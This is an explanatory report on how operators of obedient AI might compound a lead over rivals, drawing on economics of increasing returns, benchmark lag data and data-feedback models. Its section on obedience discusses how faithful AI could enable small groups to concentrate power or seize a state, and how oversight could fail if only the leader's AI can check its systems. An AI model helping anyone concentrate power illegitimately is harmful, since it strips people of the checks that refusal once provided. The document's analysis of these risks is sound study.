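# How firms and states use obedient AI to compound a lead, and how to judge whether the lead can still be reversed

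## What a self-reinforcing lead is, and what obedient AI adds

A self-reinforcing lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage that helps its holder get more of whatever produced it. A company with the best AI model may win the most customers, and their money may pay for a better model. A government may use AI to collect more tax or run a stronger army, and spend part of the gain on more AI. Economists studied such advantages in railways, typewriters and car engines long before anyone applied the idea to AI. AI adds a new source of labour, because a capable model can do much of the work that makes an organisation grow, including building the next model.

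The operator of an AI system is the firm, state or small group whose instructions the system follows. An operator's lead is its advantage over its nearest rival. Analysts can measure a lead as a time lag (the rival needs six months to match the operator's current model), as a gap in capability, or as a share of a market or of output. The choice of measure matters because a firm only two months ahead can still hold two-thirds of the customers.

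### One company's loop

In a self-reinforcing loop, an advantage produces more of the input that created it. OpenAI's chief financial officer described the company's business as such a loop in January 2026, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). The company spends money on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI. With more compute, researchers build a stronger model. The stronger model leads to better products, more people use them, and the company spends the revenue on more compute. By the company's own figures, its compute, measured in gigawatts of electrical power, rose from 0.2 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion.

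By August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) had added further links. The company learns from usage what to improve, and a chip it designed itself lowers the cost of serving each customer. Stronger models also help the company's staff find new savings, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*.

A company has obvious reasons to tell investors that its growth compounds. OpenAI's figures show growth, but they don't show that its lead over rivals is growing. If every rival also tripled its compute each year, OpenAI would be no further ahead in proportion than when it started. The figures also don't show whether revenue pays for the compute, because the two would rise together even if investors paid for the compute in the hope of revenue. Friar notes that the company must commit to compute years in advance, so at least some of the money has to come before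 the sales that will repay it.

Part of what the leader gains also reaches its rivals through diffusion, the spread of knowledge, staff, methods or model outputs. Engineers change jobs and take methods with them. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and firms that are behind can build on these. Diffusion therefore steadily reduces the lead of frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest capability available. A lead compounds only if the loop adds more to it each year than the rivals' catching up takes away.

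### Small events and increasing returns

W. Brian Arthur gave the standard economic account of how an early advantage can decide which technology wins a market. A technology has increasing returns when each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that when returns are increasing, chance events can lock a market into one technology, even an inferior one, and that the result is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

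An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes safer as more drivers choose it. Choices are mixed at first, but then one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road. Soon everyone drives on that side, and no driver gains by switching alone.

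The formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer, one preferring A and the other B. Buyers arrive in random order and choose once. If a buyer's preference is worth *p* to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value, they choose the other technology once it is more than *p/r* adopters ahead. Suppose that *p* is 10 and *r* is 1 for both types. While neither technology is more than ten adopters ahead, each buyer chooses the one they prefer, so the gap changes at random. Eventually, one technology gets eleven adopters ahead by chance. From then on, both types choose it, and its lead keeps growing. Because buyers arrive in random order, an observer who knows all their preferences can calculate each technology's odds of winning but can't predict which one will win.

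In the same example, the longer a lead grows, the larger the subsidy needed to reverse it. A subsidy worth 2 to each buyer of the other technology is enough to bring half the buyers back when the leader is eleven ahead, but it has to exceed 90 when the leader is a hundred ahead.

Arthur interprets the petrol car's victory over steam this way. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were briefly better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers switched to petrol, and their production runs widened the gap. Later engineering work suggests that steam cars might have been as good or better if they had received equal development.

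Increasing returns do not always end with one winner, though. Arthur finds that two technologies can share the market indefinitely if the improvements that come from use run out. Some technologies even get worse with adoption. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. An AI loop could stall for either reason, because more user data might stop improving a model, or the leader's own purchases might push up the price of chips. Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies. This matters a good deal for AI, because an AI company owns its model and can cut the price, refuse to sell to a rival, or keep the best version for itself. Arthur explains how a small advantage can grow into a large one, but he does not estimate how likely that is in AI.

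The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for enough superiority in technology and other means to dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that how much superiority is enough depends on what everyone else has at the time. Domination may take much more than the power to destroy, because it might require safety from every present and future attack.

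### What obedience changes

Faithful, or obedient, AI does what its operator intends, with no hidden aims and no independent judgement of whether the operator should have more power. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a similar system, which follows the intent of its instructions as well as the words and reports accurately on its actions and reasoning. Barak expects engineers to achieve this, at least approximately. Others may doubt it, but assuming he is right lets us examine the danger that comes from the operator's position separately from the danger of disobedient machines.

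Philosophers use "alignment" in a similarly narrow sense. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI as aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Neither definition requires their goals to be good.

Full obedience is a design choice, and some developers reject it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, directs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But whoever controls the training can still choose full obedience. Barak does not expect governments to deploy AI that would act like Edward Snowden, who leaked evidence of mass surveillance by American intelligence, or like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning false and did not pass it on as real.

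People like these matter because large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to carry out policies, and citizens had to comply, and when enough of them refused, the plan failed. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for its rule, since AI could do the work of the people who might have refused. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Even in ordinary business, a workforce of that size limits what its employer can do. Some employees will leave for a competitor, talk to a journalist, or decline a project they think is wrong, while copies of a faithful model will do none of these things.

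Obedience also makes it easier to turn money into work. A laboratory that wants to double its research staff has to find, recruit and train people while other laboratories compete for the same few candidates. An operator with a capable model can rent more chips and run more copies, each as skilled as the others from the start. Because the copies are obedient, the operator can give them work without a trusted supervisor for every few workers. In Arthur's terms, this weakens a common source of diminishing returns, the difficulty of hiring and managing a larger organisation. It does so only for work that the models do well, and every copy still needs hardware and electricity.

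None of this requires an AI that deceives its operator or pursues goals of its own. An unreliable AI would be more likely to hold the leader back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that operators cannot carry out a plan for power with a system they cannot control. 80,000 Hours observes that people who fear their AI might turn on them will deploy less of it. Other things being equal, better alignment therefore lets an operator do more with a lead.

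### Is obedience neutral?

Some researchers conclude that solving alignment would not solve the problem of concentrated power, and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a few people in control of very capable aligned AI could take control of everyone else, and that no human can plausibly be trusted with so much power. They also argue that alignment need not, in principle, raise the risk of misuse, though many current techniques plausibly do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group might use control of such AI to seize a state.

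One counterargument is that obedient AI doesn't favour anyone in particular. A rival can use its own AI to close the gap, a competition authority can have AI read a million internal emails, and a citizens' group can use it to trace lobbying money. Barak leans towards this view in a Windows on Theory essay, arguing that society can cope with some badly directed AI as long as the vast majority of the computing that runs AI serves responsible actors and defenders do their share of the work. Barak also expects competition to spread access, because a company that holds back its best model for long will lose customers to a rival that releases a similar one. 80,000 Hours is worried on the whole but accepts that power might stay spread out without special effort, because automated research might speed progress only a little and those who hold power today will fight to keep it.

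The reply is right about obedience itself, but the protection it promises depends on whether others have access to AI comparable to the leader's. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares the situation to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars, which works if the police cars are about as fast. According to the post, the top AI companies have been within a few months of one another over the past couple of years, which is close enough for one company's AI to serve as a check on another's. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months may produce a much larger gap in capability. A three-month lead is worth about 19% on a measure of capability that doubles every year, but a factor of eight on one that doubles every month. With a gap that large, the leader might have the only AI good enough to check its own systems.

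The number of copies of a model that an organization can run matters as well as the model's quality. If a regulator has the same model as the company it oversees but a thousandth of the chips, it can examine roughly a thousandth as much material. Open-weight models do not solve this, because they still need hardware that only a few firms control. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

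Part of the pessimists' case holds even if everyone has equal access to obedient AI. Soldiers had leverage over their commander because they could refuse orders. If the commander no longer needs soldiers, giving each of them a faithful AI does not restore that leverage. Obedient AI gives little advantage to either of two organisations with similar means, but it favours the head of an organisation over the people the organisation used to depend on. Contests between the leading organisation and its outside rivals then depend on who has better models and who can run more copies.

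### From a lead to an assessment

A large lead is not necessarily harmful or irreversible. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when an actor uses AI to acquire power, uses that power to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A company can lead for a decade because people prefer its product, without going on to disempower people or entrench its position. A sole leader might be safer in one respect, since it would face less pressure to skimp on testing, although 80,000 Hours thinks there are other ways to relieve that pressure.

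A lead is reversed when competitors, regulators or voters remove or greatly reduce it, or the power it gives the operator. Reversal becomes infeasible when those who want it lack the time, money or cooperation it requires. This can happen well before an operator dominates the world. For example, a rival that needs five years to build equivalent data centres cannot restrain a leader that needs only two to change the law in its own favour.

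Judging a particular lead takes four steps:

1. State the lead in one unit and measure it on at least two dates.
2. Estimate its carry-over, the multiple of this year's lead that remains next year after the operator's own feedback and its rivals' catching up. Above 1, the lead compounds.
3. Trace each loop separately: user data, money and compute, AI research, talent, influence over rules and, for states, control at home and growth against other countries. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output that a 1% change in its input causes. Multiplied together, the elasticities give the loop gain, the percentage by which a 1% rise at one point comes back to that point.
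4. Work out what competitors, regulators and voters would each have to do to reverse the lead, and whether they could do it before the lead outgrows their means.

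## Measuring the lead and testing whether it compounds

Before measuring a lead, an analyst has to decide whose lead it is, what it is a lead in, and how to measure it. Each choice can change the measured lead by months.

### Whose lead, in what, and on which scale

Many published figures compare groups, such as American with Chinese developers, or closed models with open-weight ones. A group's lead is at least as large as its best member's, and larger if that member's nearest rival is in the same group. Haselhorst, who plots how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, suggests using the same method to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anyone worried about a single company needs such a comparison between companies. A national figure matters more if the government can direct what its companies do with their models.

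The size of a lead also depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) reports a four-month average lag since January 2026 on the research group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity figure is the relevant one if the fear is that an operator could break into its rivals' computers, while a sales forecast needs a measure of price and everyday usefulness.

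Two indices can disagree about how far the same model trails. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. By scaling01's count, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was good at coding. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the ability score that best fits all its results.

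The measured lead also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The newsletter Interconnects argues against averaging across a set of tests because a single average hides such differences.

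These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. As Epoch AI notes, the true gap is probably larger when closed developers hold back stronger models.

### Months behind and points behind

Epoch AI equated the average four-month lag with 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies progress of roughly 2 points a month. If both sides progressed twice as fast and the follower stayed four months behind, the gap would double to 16 points, even though the lead in months had not changed. If the gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would shrink to two months, although the follower would be no closer in ability.

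It is better to measure the lead in months when judging whether a rival or a regulator can act in time, and in points when judging what the leader's systems could do to the follower's if the two met today.

A lag in months can also refer to the past or to the future. Published figures usually give the time since the leader had the ability that the follower has now. To judge whether a lead is reversible, it is more useful to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two figures match only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. Suppose the gap is 8 points, the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower gains 1. The follower is four months behind by the first measure, but it needs eight months to reach the leader's present position. If the leader keeps its pace, it will have gained another 16 points by then.

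scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's backward-looking lag at about five months. If Chinese models continued their trend on the same index, one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. Moonshot's own trend gave 8.6 months. The backward-looking figure did not reflect Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 was well below it and closer to models from February and March. A leader can therefore make a large jump without changing the usual measure of its lead. The forward-looking figure does reflect the jump, but it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's chips, staff and methods.

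### A test for compounding

The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. Choose a measure of capability for which ratios make sense, such as the amount of work a system can do in a day. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by its nearest rival's. When *L* is 0, the two are equal. When *L* is 1, the leader is about 2.7 times as capable. Next year's lead is then

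*cL* + *d*

where *c* is the carry-over and *d* is the yearly push from unequal inputs. The push comes from advantages that do not depend on the lead itself, such as a government grant or cheap electricity. The carry-over has two parts. If the leader's feedback adds a fraction *f* to the lead each year and the rivals' catching up removes a fraction *k*, then *c* = 1 + *f* − *k*.

Here is what happens to a lead of 1.0 when *d* is 0.5:

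| Year | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 5.0 | no limit |

With a carry-over of 0.5, the lead loses half its size each year and settles at 1.0, where the push replaces what is lost. With a carry-over of 1.1, each year's gain is larger than the last, and by the third year the leader is about 20 times as capable as its rival.

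A carry-over below 1 can still produce a large lead. In the middle column, the carry-over is 0.9, so the lead does not compound, but it still grows for years and approaches 5.0, a ratio of about 150. A rival might be out of the competition long before the lead stopped growing.

The difference between the columns matters when somebody tries to reverse the lead. Suppose a regulator removes the push, so that *d* becomes 0. With a carry-over of 0.5, the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With a carry-over of 1.1, it still grows to 1.1 and then 1.21. In that case, the regulator also has to weaken the feedback, speed up the rivals' catching up, or give the rivals a push of their own. If the rivals' inputs are better by enough to make *d* equal to −0.5, a lead of 1.0 shrinks to 0.6 in a year even with a carry-over of 1.1. A lead above 5.0 would keep growing despite the same push, so the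 rivals need help early.

Diffusion alone can determine whether a lead compounds. If feedback adds 30% to the lead each year and rivals remove 80%, the carry-over is 0.5, so the lead halves each year. If the leader becomes secretive and rivals remove only 20%, the carry-over is 1.1 and the lead grows by 10% a year, even though the leader's own feedback loop hasn't changed.

Two measurements show whether a lead has grown, but they can't separate the carry-over from the push. If the carry-over and the push both stay constant, three measurements are enough, because the second change divided by the first equals the carry-over. A lead that goes from 1.0 to 1.6 to 2.26 has changes of 0.6 and 0.66, so its carry-over is 1.1. A lead that goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 also grows twice, but its carry-over is only 0.5.

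Real measurements are rarely precise enough to calculate carry-over reliably. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average open-weight lag at three months, or about 7 points. The later figure of 8 points has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. With errors that large, dividing one small change by another could give almost any value for carry-over, so an analyst also has to trace the separate loops.

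### How loops combine

Loops that look harmless separately can compound together. Suppose an operator leads in revenue and in research, and only 0.6 of each lead carries over to the next year, so each would fade alone. But revenue pays for research and better models attract customers, so each lead also adds half its size to the other every year. If the two leads are equal, their joint carry-over is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and both grow by 10% a year.

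An observer could easily miss this at the start. If the operator starts with a revenue lead of 1.0 and no research lead, after one year its revenue lead has dropped to 0.6, which looks like a success for its rivals, but its research lead has risen to 0.5. The next year, the revenue lead is 0.61 and the research lead is 0.60. From then on, both grow by about 10% a year, and the revenue lead passes its original level in the eighth year.

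The leads compound only if both links work. If revenue pays for research but better models bring in no extra customers, the joint carry-over stays at 0.6. When each lead would fade alone, the pair compounds only if the product of the two transfers exceeds the product of the two yearly losses. In the example, the transfers multiply to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and the losses to 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). If one transfer fell to 0.3, the product of the transfers would be 0.15, and the pair would slowly fade. A regulator could therefore try to stop the compounding by targeting whichever link is easier to weaken.

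The loop gain gives the same result if the elasticities measure each effect after it has fully built up. A permanent 1% rise in relative revenue adds 0.5% to relative research capability in the first year. Because 60% of each year's gain carries over, the effect eventually reaches 1.25%. The return link has the same elasticity, so the loop gain is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Multiplying only the first-year effects would give 0.25, wrongly suggesting that the loop is weak.

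### Does the leader try harder than its rivals?

So far, the carry-over has been a fixed number. In a real market it depends partly on how hard each side tries, and economists have studied at length whether leaders or followers have more reason to try. They call the tendency of a lead to grow "increasing dominance".

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms selling to one buyer after another. Each sale gives the seller experience, which lowers its costs. Dominance is increasing if the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. Under a stronger condition, "increasing increasing dominance", the leader's chance of winning rises with the length of its lead. By the test above, a leader that wins 60% of sales regardless of its lead gets a constant push. A lead compounds only if the leader's chance of winning rises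 as it gets further ahead.

Cabral and Riordan proved that the stronger condition holds if firms care very little or very much about future profits, but not always in between. They also constructed cases in which a firm learns all it can from two sales and dominance does not increase at all. A firm may sell cheaply to gain experience or to stop its rival from gaining any. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) calls these the advantage-building and advantage-denying motives. A frontier developer that sells access to its model below cost could have either motive or both.

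A leader may gain less from research than a newcomer because it already has profits to lose. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would raise this to 120. The monopolist would gain only 20, while a newcomer that could take the whole market with the same invention would gain 120. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that monopoly power "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation". But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market, so the monopolist had no reason to fear that a rival would invent first.

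Richard Gilbert and David Newbery removed that assumption in 1982. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research gets it. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the whole market and earns, for example, 120. If the newcomer wins, the two firms compete, and the newcomer earns 60 and the monopolist 30. The newcomer will therefore spend up to 60, but the monopolist will spend up to 90, the difference between 120 and 30, and so pre-empts the newcomer. If the invention makes the old technology worthless, the monopolist loses this advantage, because the newcomer would also earn 120 by winning and would bid just as much.

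*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) lists the strong assumptions that the pre-emption result needs. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win, the patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if discovery is uncertain and the invention replaces the old technology, the monopolist invests less than the newcomer, as Arrow's reasoning suggests. The pre-emption result applies poorly to AI models, because nobody holds a patent on a level of capability and several companies can reach it by different routes. It applies better when a leader can buy something exclusive, such as a chip factory's entire output for a year.

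Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) generalised the argument in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*. They modelled two firms whose efforts move the gap between them, and found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. In the patent example, the industry earns 120 with one firm and 90 with two, which favours a wider gap. But combined payoffs also include the cost of effort, and expectations about effort can be self-fulfilling. In some equilibria, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other influence favours the leader.

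A follower may also choose worse projects. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two laboratories with fixed budgets that choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader prefers that outcome, but the follower can catch up only by succeeding where the leader fails. The follower therefore tends to take the less promising line and, on average, falls further behind. This holds when there are two competitors, the follower is far behind, and the lines are almost equally promising. When one line is much better, both laboratories choose it.

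How much a head start discourages rivals depends on how uncertain the research is. If research is certain to succeed after a fixed amount of spending, a small lead can be enough to make the follower give up, as in some of the models that *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* discusses. When success is uncertain, the follower has a reason to continue. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert describes, some leaders cut their spending and rely on what they already know while followers spend more to catch up.

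Some evidence suggests that Arrow's effect can be strong in practice. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to pre-empt them, but innovated later. Fear of losing sales of their existing products explained at least 51% of the delay.

We can't count on AI leaders slowing down in the same way. A developer with a rival a few months behind can't protect its old model by holding back a better one, because customers would leave. Arrow's effect should become stronger only once the leader is secure, when the lead may already be hard to reverse. All these economic models also assume that both sides want profit. A government seeking military superiority, or a founder who values power above income, would have less reason to hold back to protect existing sales.

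### Common errors

Growth in a leader's revenue, such as OpenAI's, does not by itself show that its lead is growing. But growth can matter even when the leader's proportional lead stays the same. If a leader's revenue rises from $20 billion to $40 billion while its rival's rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, the ratio is still two to one, but the difference has doubled, which helps the leader in a bidding war for a single asset. Growth can also help the rival. If a competitive data centre costs $15 billion, the rival's annual revenue is now enough to cover it, which it wasn't before.

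A high share may not last. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the software company Village, identifies the strongest model available at each budget. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets in June 2026, but at 3% by the end of October. When buyers only want the best model for their money, a slightly better release can take a large share and then lose it to the next release.

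Judging whether a leader's market share will last requires knowing why its customers stay. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, calls sales contestable if they move to whoever offers better value. Strong brand loyalty or high switching costs make sales less contestable and give challengers less reason to innovate, since even a better product would win few customers. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes tracking indicators such as switching, the entry and growth of new firms, and access to strategic inputs alongside market power. A leader with 80% of the market whose customers are on monthly contracts may be easier to displace than one with 50% whose customers have built software around its model.

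The third error is to extend a trend past a bottleneck. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the lag of open-weight models and found that it would reach zero on that date. On that day, Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Doubleword's own data gave reason to doubt the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had already fallen from 15 months to one or two, leaving little more to gain.

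An index's scale can also distort a trend. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but never if trends on Epoch AI's index did. The Artificial Analysis index stops at 100, so a leader near the top has less room to improve. The cap can't fully explain the difference, because two Chinese developers still had the fastest peak progress after scaling01 adjusted for it.

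Forecasts of a runaway leader can contain the same mistake. A carry-over of 1.1 describes one period, given the chips, electricity, data and customers available then. If feedback adds 30% to the lead each year and rivals remove 20%, the carry-over is 1.1. If an electricity shortage then cuts the 30% to 10% and rivals still remove 20%, the carry-over drops to 0.9. The lead may keep growing for a while if the push is large enough, but it will no longer compound.

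## Testing the data loop: does more use make a better product that rivals cannot match?

The first loop to test starts with an operator's users, who leave records of what they asked a model for and what they did with the answers. The operator uses those records to improve the model, and the better model attracts more people. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, call this data-enabled learning.

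Each link in the loop depends on conditions that may not hold. Use produces helpful data only if the operator can record it, has permission to train on it, and can tell from the record whether an answer was good. More data improves the model only if it adds something the operator's earlier records lack, and it widens the lead only if rivals can't get the same thing elsewhere. A better model attracts users only if people notice the difference and care enough to switch.

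### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

Hagiu and Wright distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everybody. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic better as more drivers use it. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat adapts to one household.

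Their model, which a working paper of June 2020 sets out in full, has an incumbent and an entrant selling to the same consumers period after period. A product's value is its standalone value plus the value of what the firm has learned from past sales. Either firm may sell below cost to win customers and their data. The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over *t* = 0, 1, 2, … of δ^*t* × [*f*_I(*t*) − *f*_E(*t*)]

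Here *f*_I(*t*) is what the incumbent's learning would be worth *t* periods from now if it won every sale until then, and *f*_E(*t*) is the same for the entrant. The discount factor δ is the weight firms give to next period's money relative to this period's. Δ is therefore a weighted average of the gap in learning over time, and the present gap is only its first term.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has learned all it can, which is worth 10 to each customer. The entrant starts with no data but gains 5 from each of its first two periods of sales, which brings it level with the incumbent. Δ is then only 1.45. If the entrant needed ten periods to catch up, Δ would be 4.14. If a better algorithm let it reach 12 in two periods, Δ would be −0.26, and it could win despite starting with no data and a slightly worse standalone product.

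These results depend on the entrant's ability to subsidise its first customers. If both products had to be free, consumers would compare them as they are today, and the entrant would need a standalone advantage of 10, which is a problem for anyone challenging a free chatbot. The model also assumes that investors will cover the entrant's early losses.

Whichever firm wins the first sale wins all the later ones, and its advantage grows until its learning reaches a ceiling. The shape of the learning curve affects which firm wins. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, on which more data helps little until a firm has enough of it, then a lot, then little again. If neither firm has reached the steep part of the curve, a technique that lets both reach it with less data helps the incumbent, because the incumbent gets there first. If both are already on the steep part, a technique that leaves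 less to learn helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its advantage.

A firm wins under the same condition with either kind of learning, but it earns more from across-user learning. With within-user learning, customers who think ahead see that each purchase will make it harder to leave, so they demand a lower price.

### When customers' expectations matter

A product has a network effect when each user gains from other people choosing it too. An inferior product can then win because everyone expects it to. Across-user learning alone does not create this problem if people can switch freely, because they can use the best product available now and switch later. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the problem appears if the product improves while customers are using it, if they pay once for something they will use for years, or if the product combines across-user and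 within-user learning.

The combination is especially relevant to AI assistants because it creates a network effect even when the product is free. Users have to stay with one assistant to benefit from a long personal history, so they will prefer the one that other people's data will improve.

Suppose two firms start with no data, and δ is again 0.9. After a firm has had all the users for one period, across-user learning is worth 4 to each user, and a user's own history is worth 1. If everyone expects the first firm to win, the second has to be better by δ times the smaller value, or 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If a user's own history is worth 6 instead, the smaller value is 4, and the second firm has to be better by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An assistant that remembers each user better can therefore make a company's general data advantage harder to overcome.

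### Why data advantages are often smaller than they look

Hagiu and Wright's model shows how a data loop can work, but in *Is knowledge power?*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they argue that people often overstate the advantage it gives. Customers may care more about other features. A smart television can record everything its owner watches, but buyers mostly want a good picture. A product may also learn nearly everything it needs from a modest amount of data. Nest, the first maker of smart thermostats, soon faced strong competitors because a thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly.

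Even valuable data may not stay exclusive or useful. It can go out of date, and rivals can copy visible improvements. In AI, they can do so unusually directly through distillation. Rivals may also find substitute data. Speech-recognition software once needed training on each user's voice, but developers can now train it in advance on existing databases, and many companies offer it. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) describes naturally strong data loops, such as those of Google Search, Google Maps and Spotify, as rare. In most businesses, customers' use of a product is harder to interpret, and the firm has to ask them for feedback or pay people to process the data.

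Diminishing returns are a large part of the argument. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.2. Ten times the data would then cut the error rate by 37%. That is 3.7 percentage points if the error rate was 10%, but only 0.37 points if it was already 1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would take 100,000 times as much data.

But a small reduction in errors can be worth a lot. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where rare situations can kill people and going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy matters more than reaching 90%. Small reductions also matter in long tasks. If an AI agent has to complete 100 steps, any error ruins the result, and errors are independent, then a 1% error rate per step gives it a 37% chance of success, while a 0.63% error rate gives it a 53% chance. An analyst should therefore measure what customers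 can do with the improved model, as well as its test score.

### A model in which the market tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, are much more pessimistic about competition. In their model, two firms take turns to invest in quality, and consumers move towards the better product. Raising quality by *x* costs a firm

γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is its share of demand in the previous period, α is the importance of user data, and γ is the general difficulty of innovation. If α is 0.5, the data term is 0.1*x* for a leader with 80% of users and 0.4*x* for a rival with 20%. The rival's first small improvement therefore costs four times as much. The leader can afford to improve more, which brings it more users and lowers its costs again.

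Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that, from almost any starting gap in quality, one firm eventually takes the whole market. How soon this happens depends on α. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, at most 11% of the possible starting gaps leave both firms with customers throughout 20 periods. If α is 0.05, that limit rises to 78%, so tipping could take far longer. Once the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate. The follower gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader can then cut its own spending. The leader may also use its data to enter a related market and tip that one.

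The result requires that quality has no upper limit, so that more data always makes further improvement cheaper. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, a follower could catch up as the leader approached it. In their model, firms also keep their data private and compete only on quality, so a follower can't attract users with low prices as Hagiu and Wright's entrant does. The model is a better guide when a leader is still learning a lot from each additional user and its challengers can't afford to subsidise their own users.

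### What web search shows

Several groups of economists have measured parts of the loop in web search, where a click indicates which result a user wanted.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data improves search results by varying the amount of data a small search engine used while keeping its algorithm fixed. According to the study's supplement, the engine was Cliqz, a privacy-oriented product with its own index, and human assessors rated its results. More data about rare queries improved the results. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data and accounted for the overall differences in quality between search engines. A small engine can therefore lack the data it needs for most of its searches.

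Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo search data that an engine learns more efficiently across users when it has more data about each user. Studies that count only searches might therefore underestimate the leader's advantage. In the Yahoo data, an increase from 1 to 5,000 searches for a query raised the share of users who clicked the top result by three to five percentage points.

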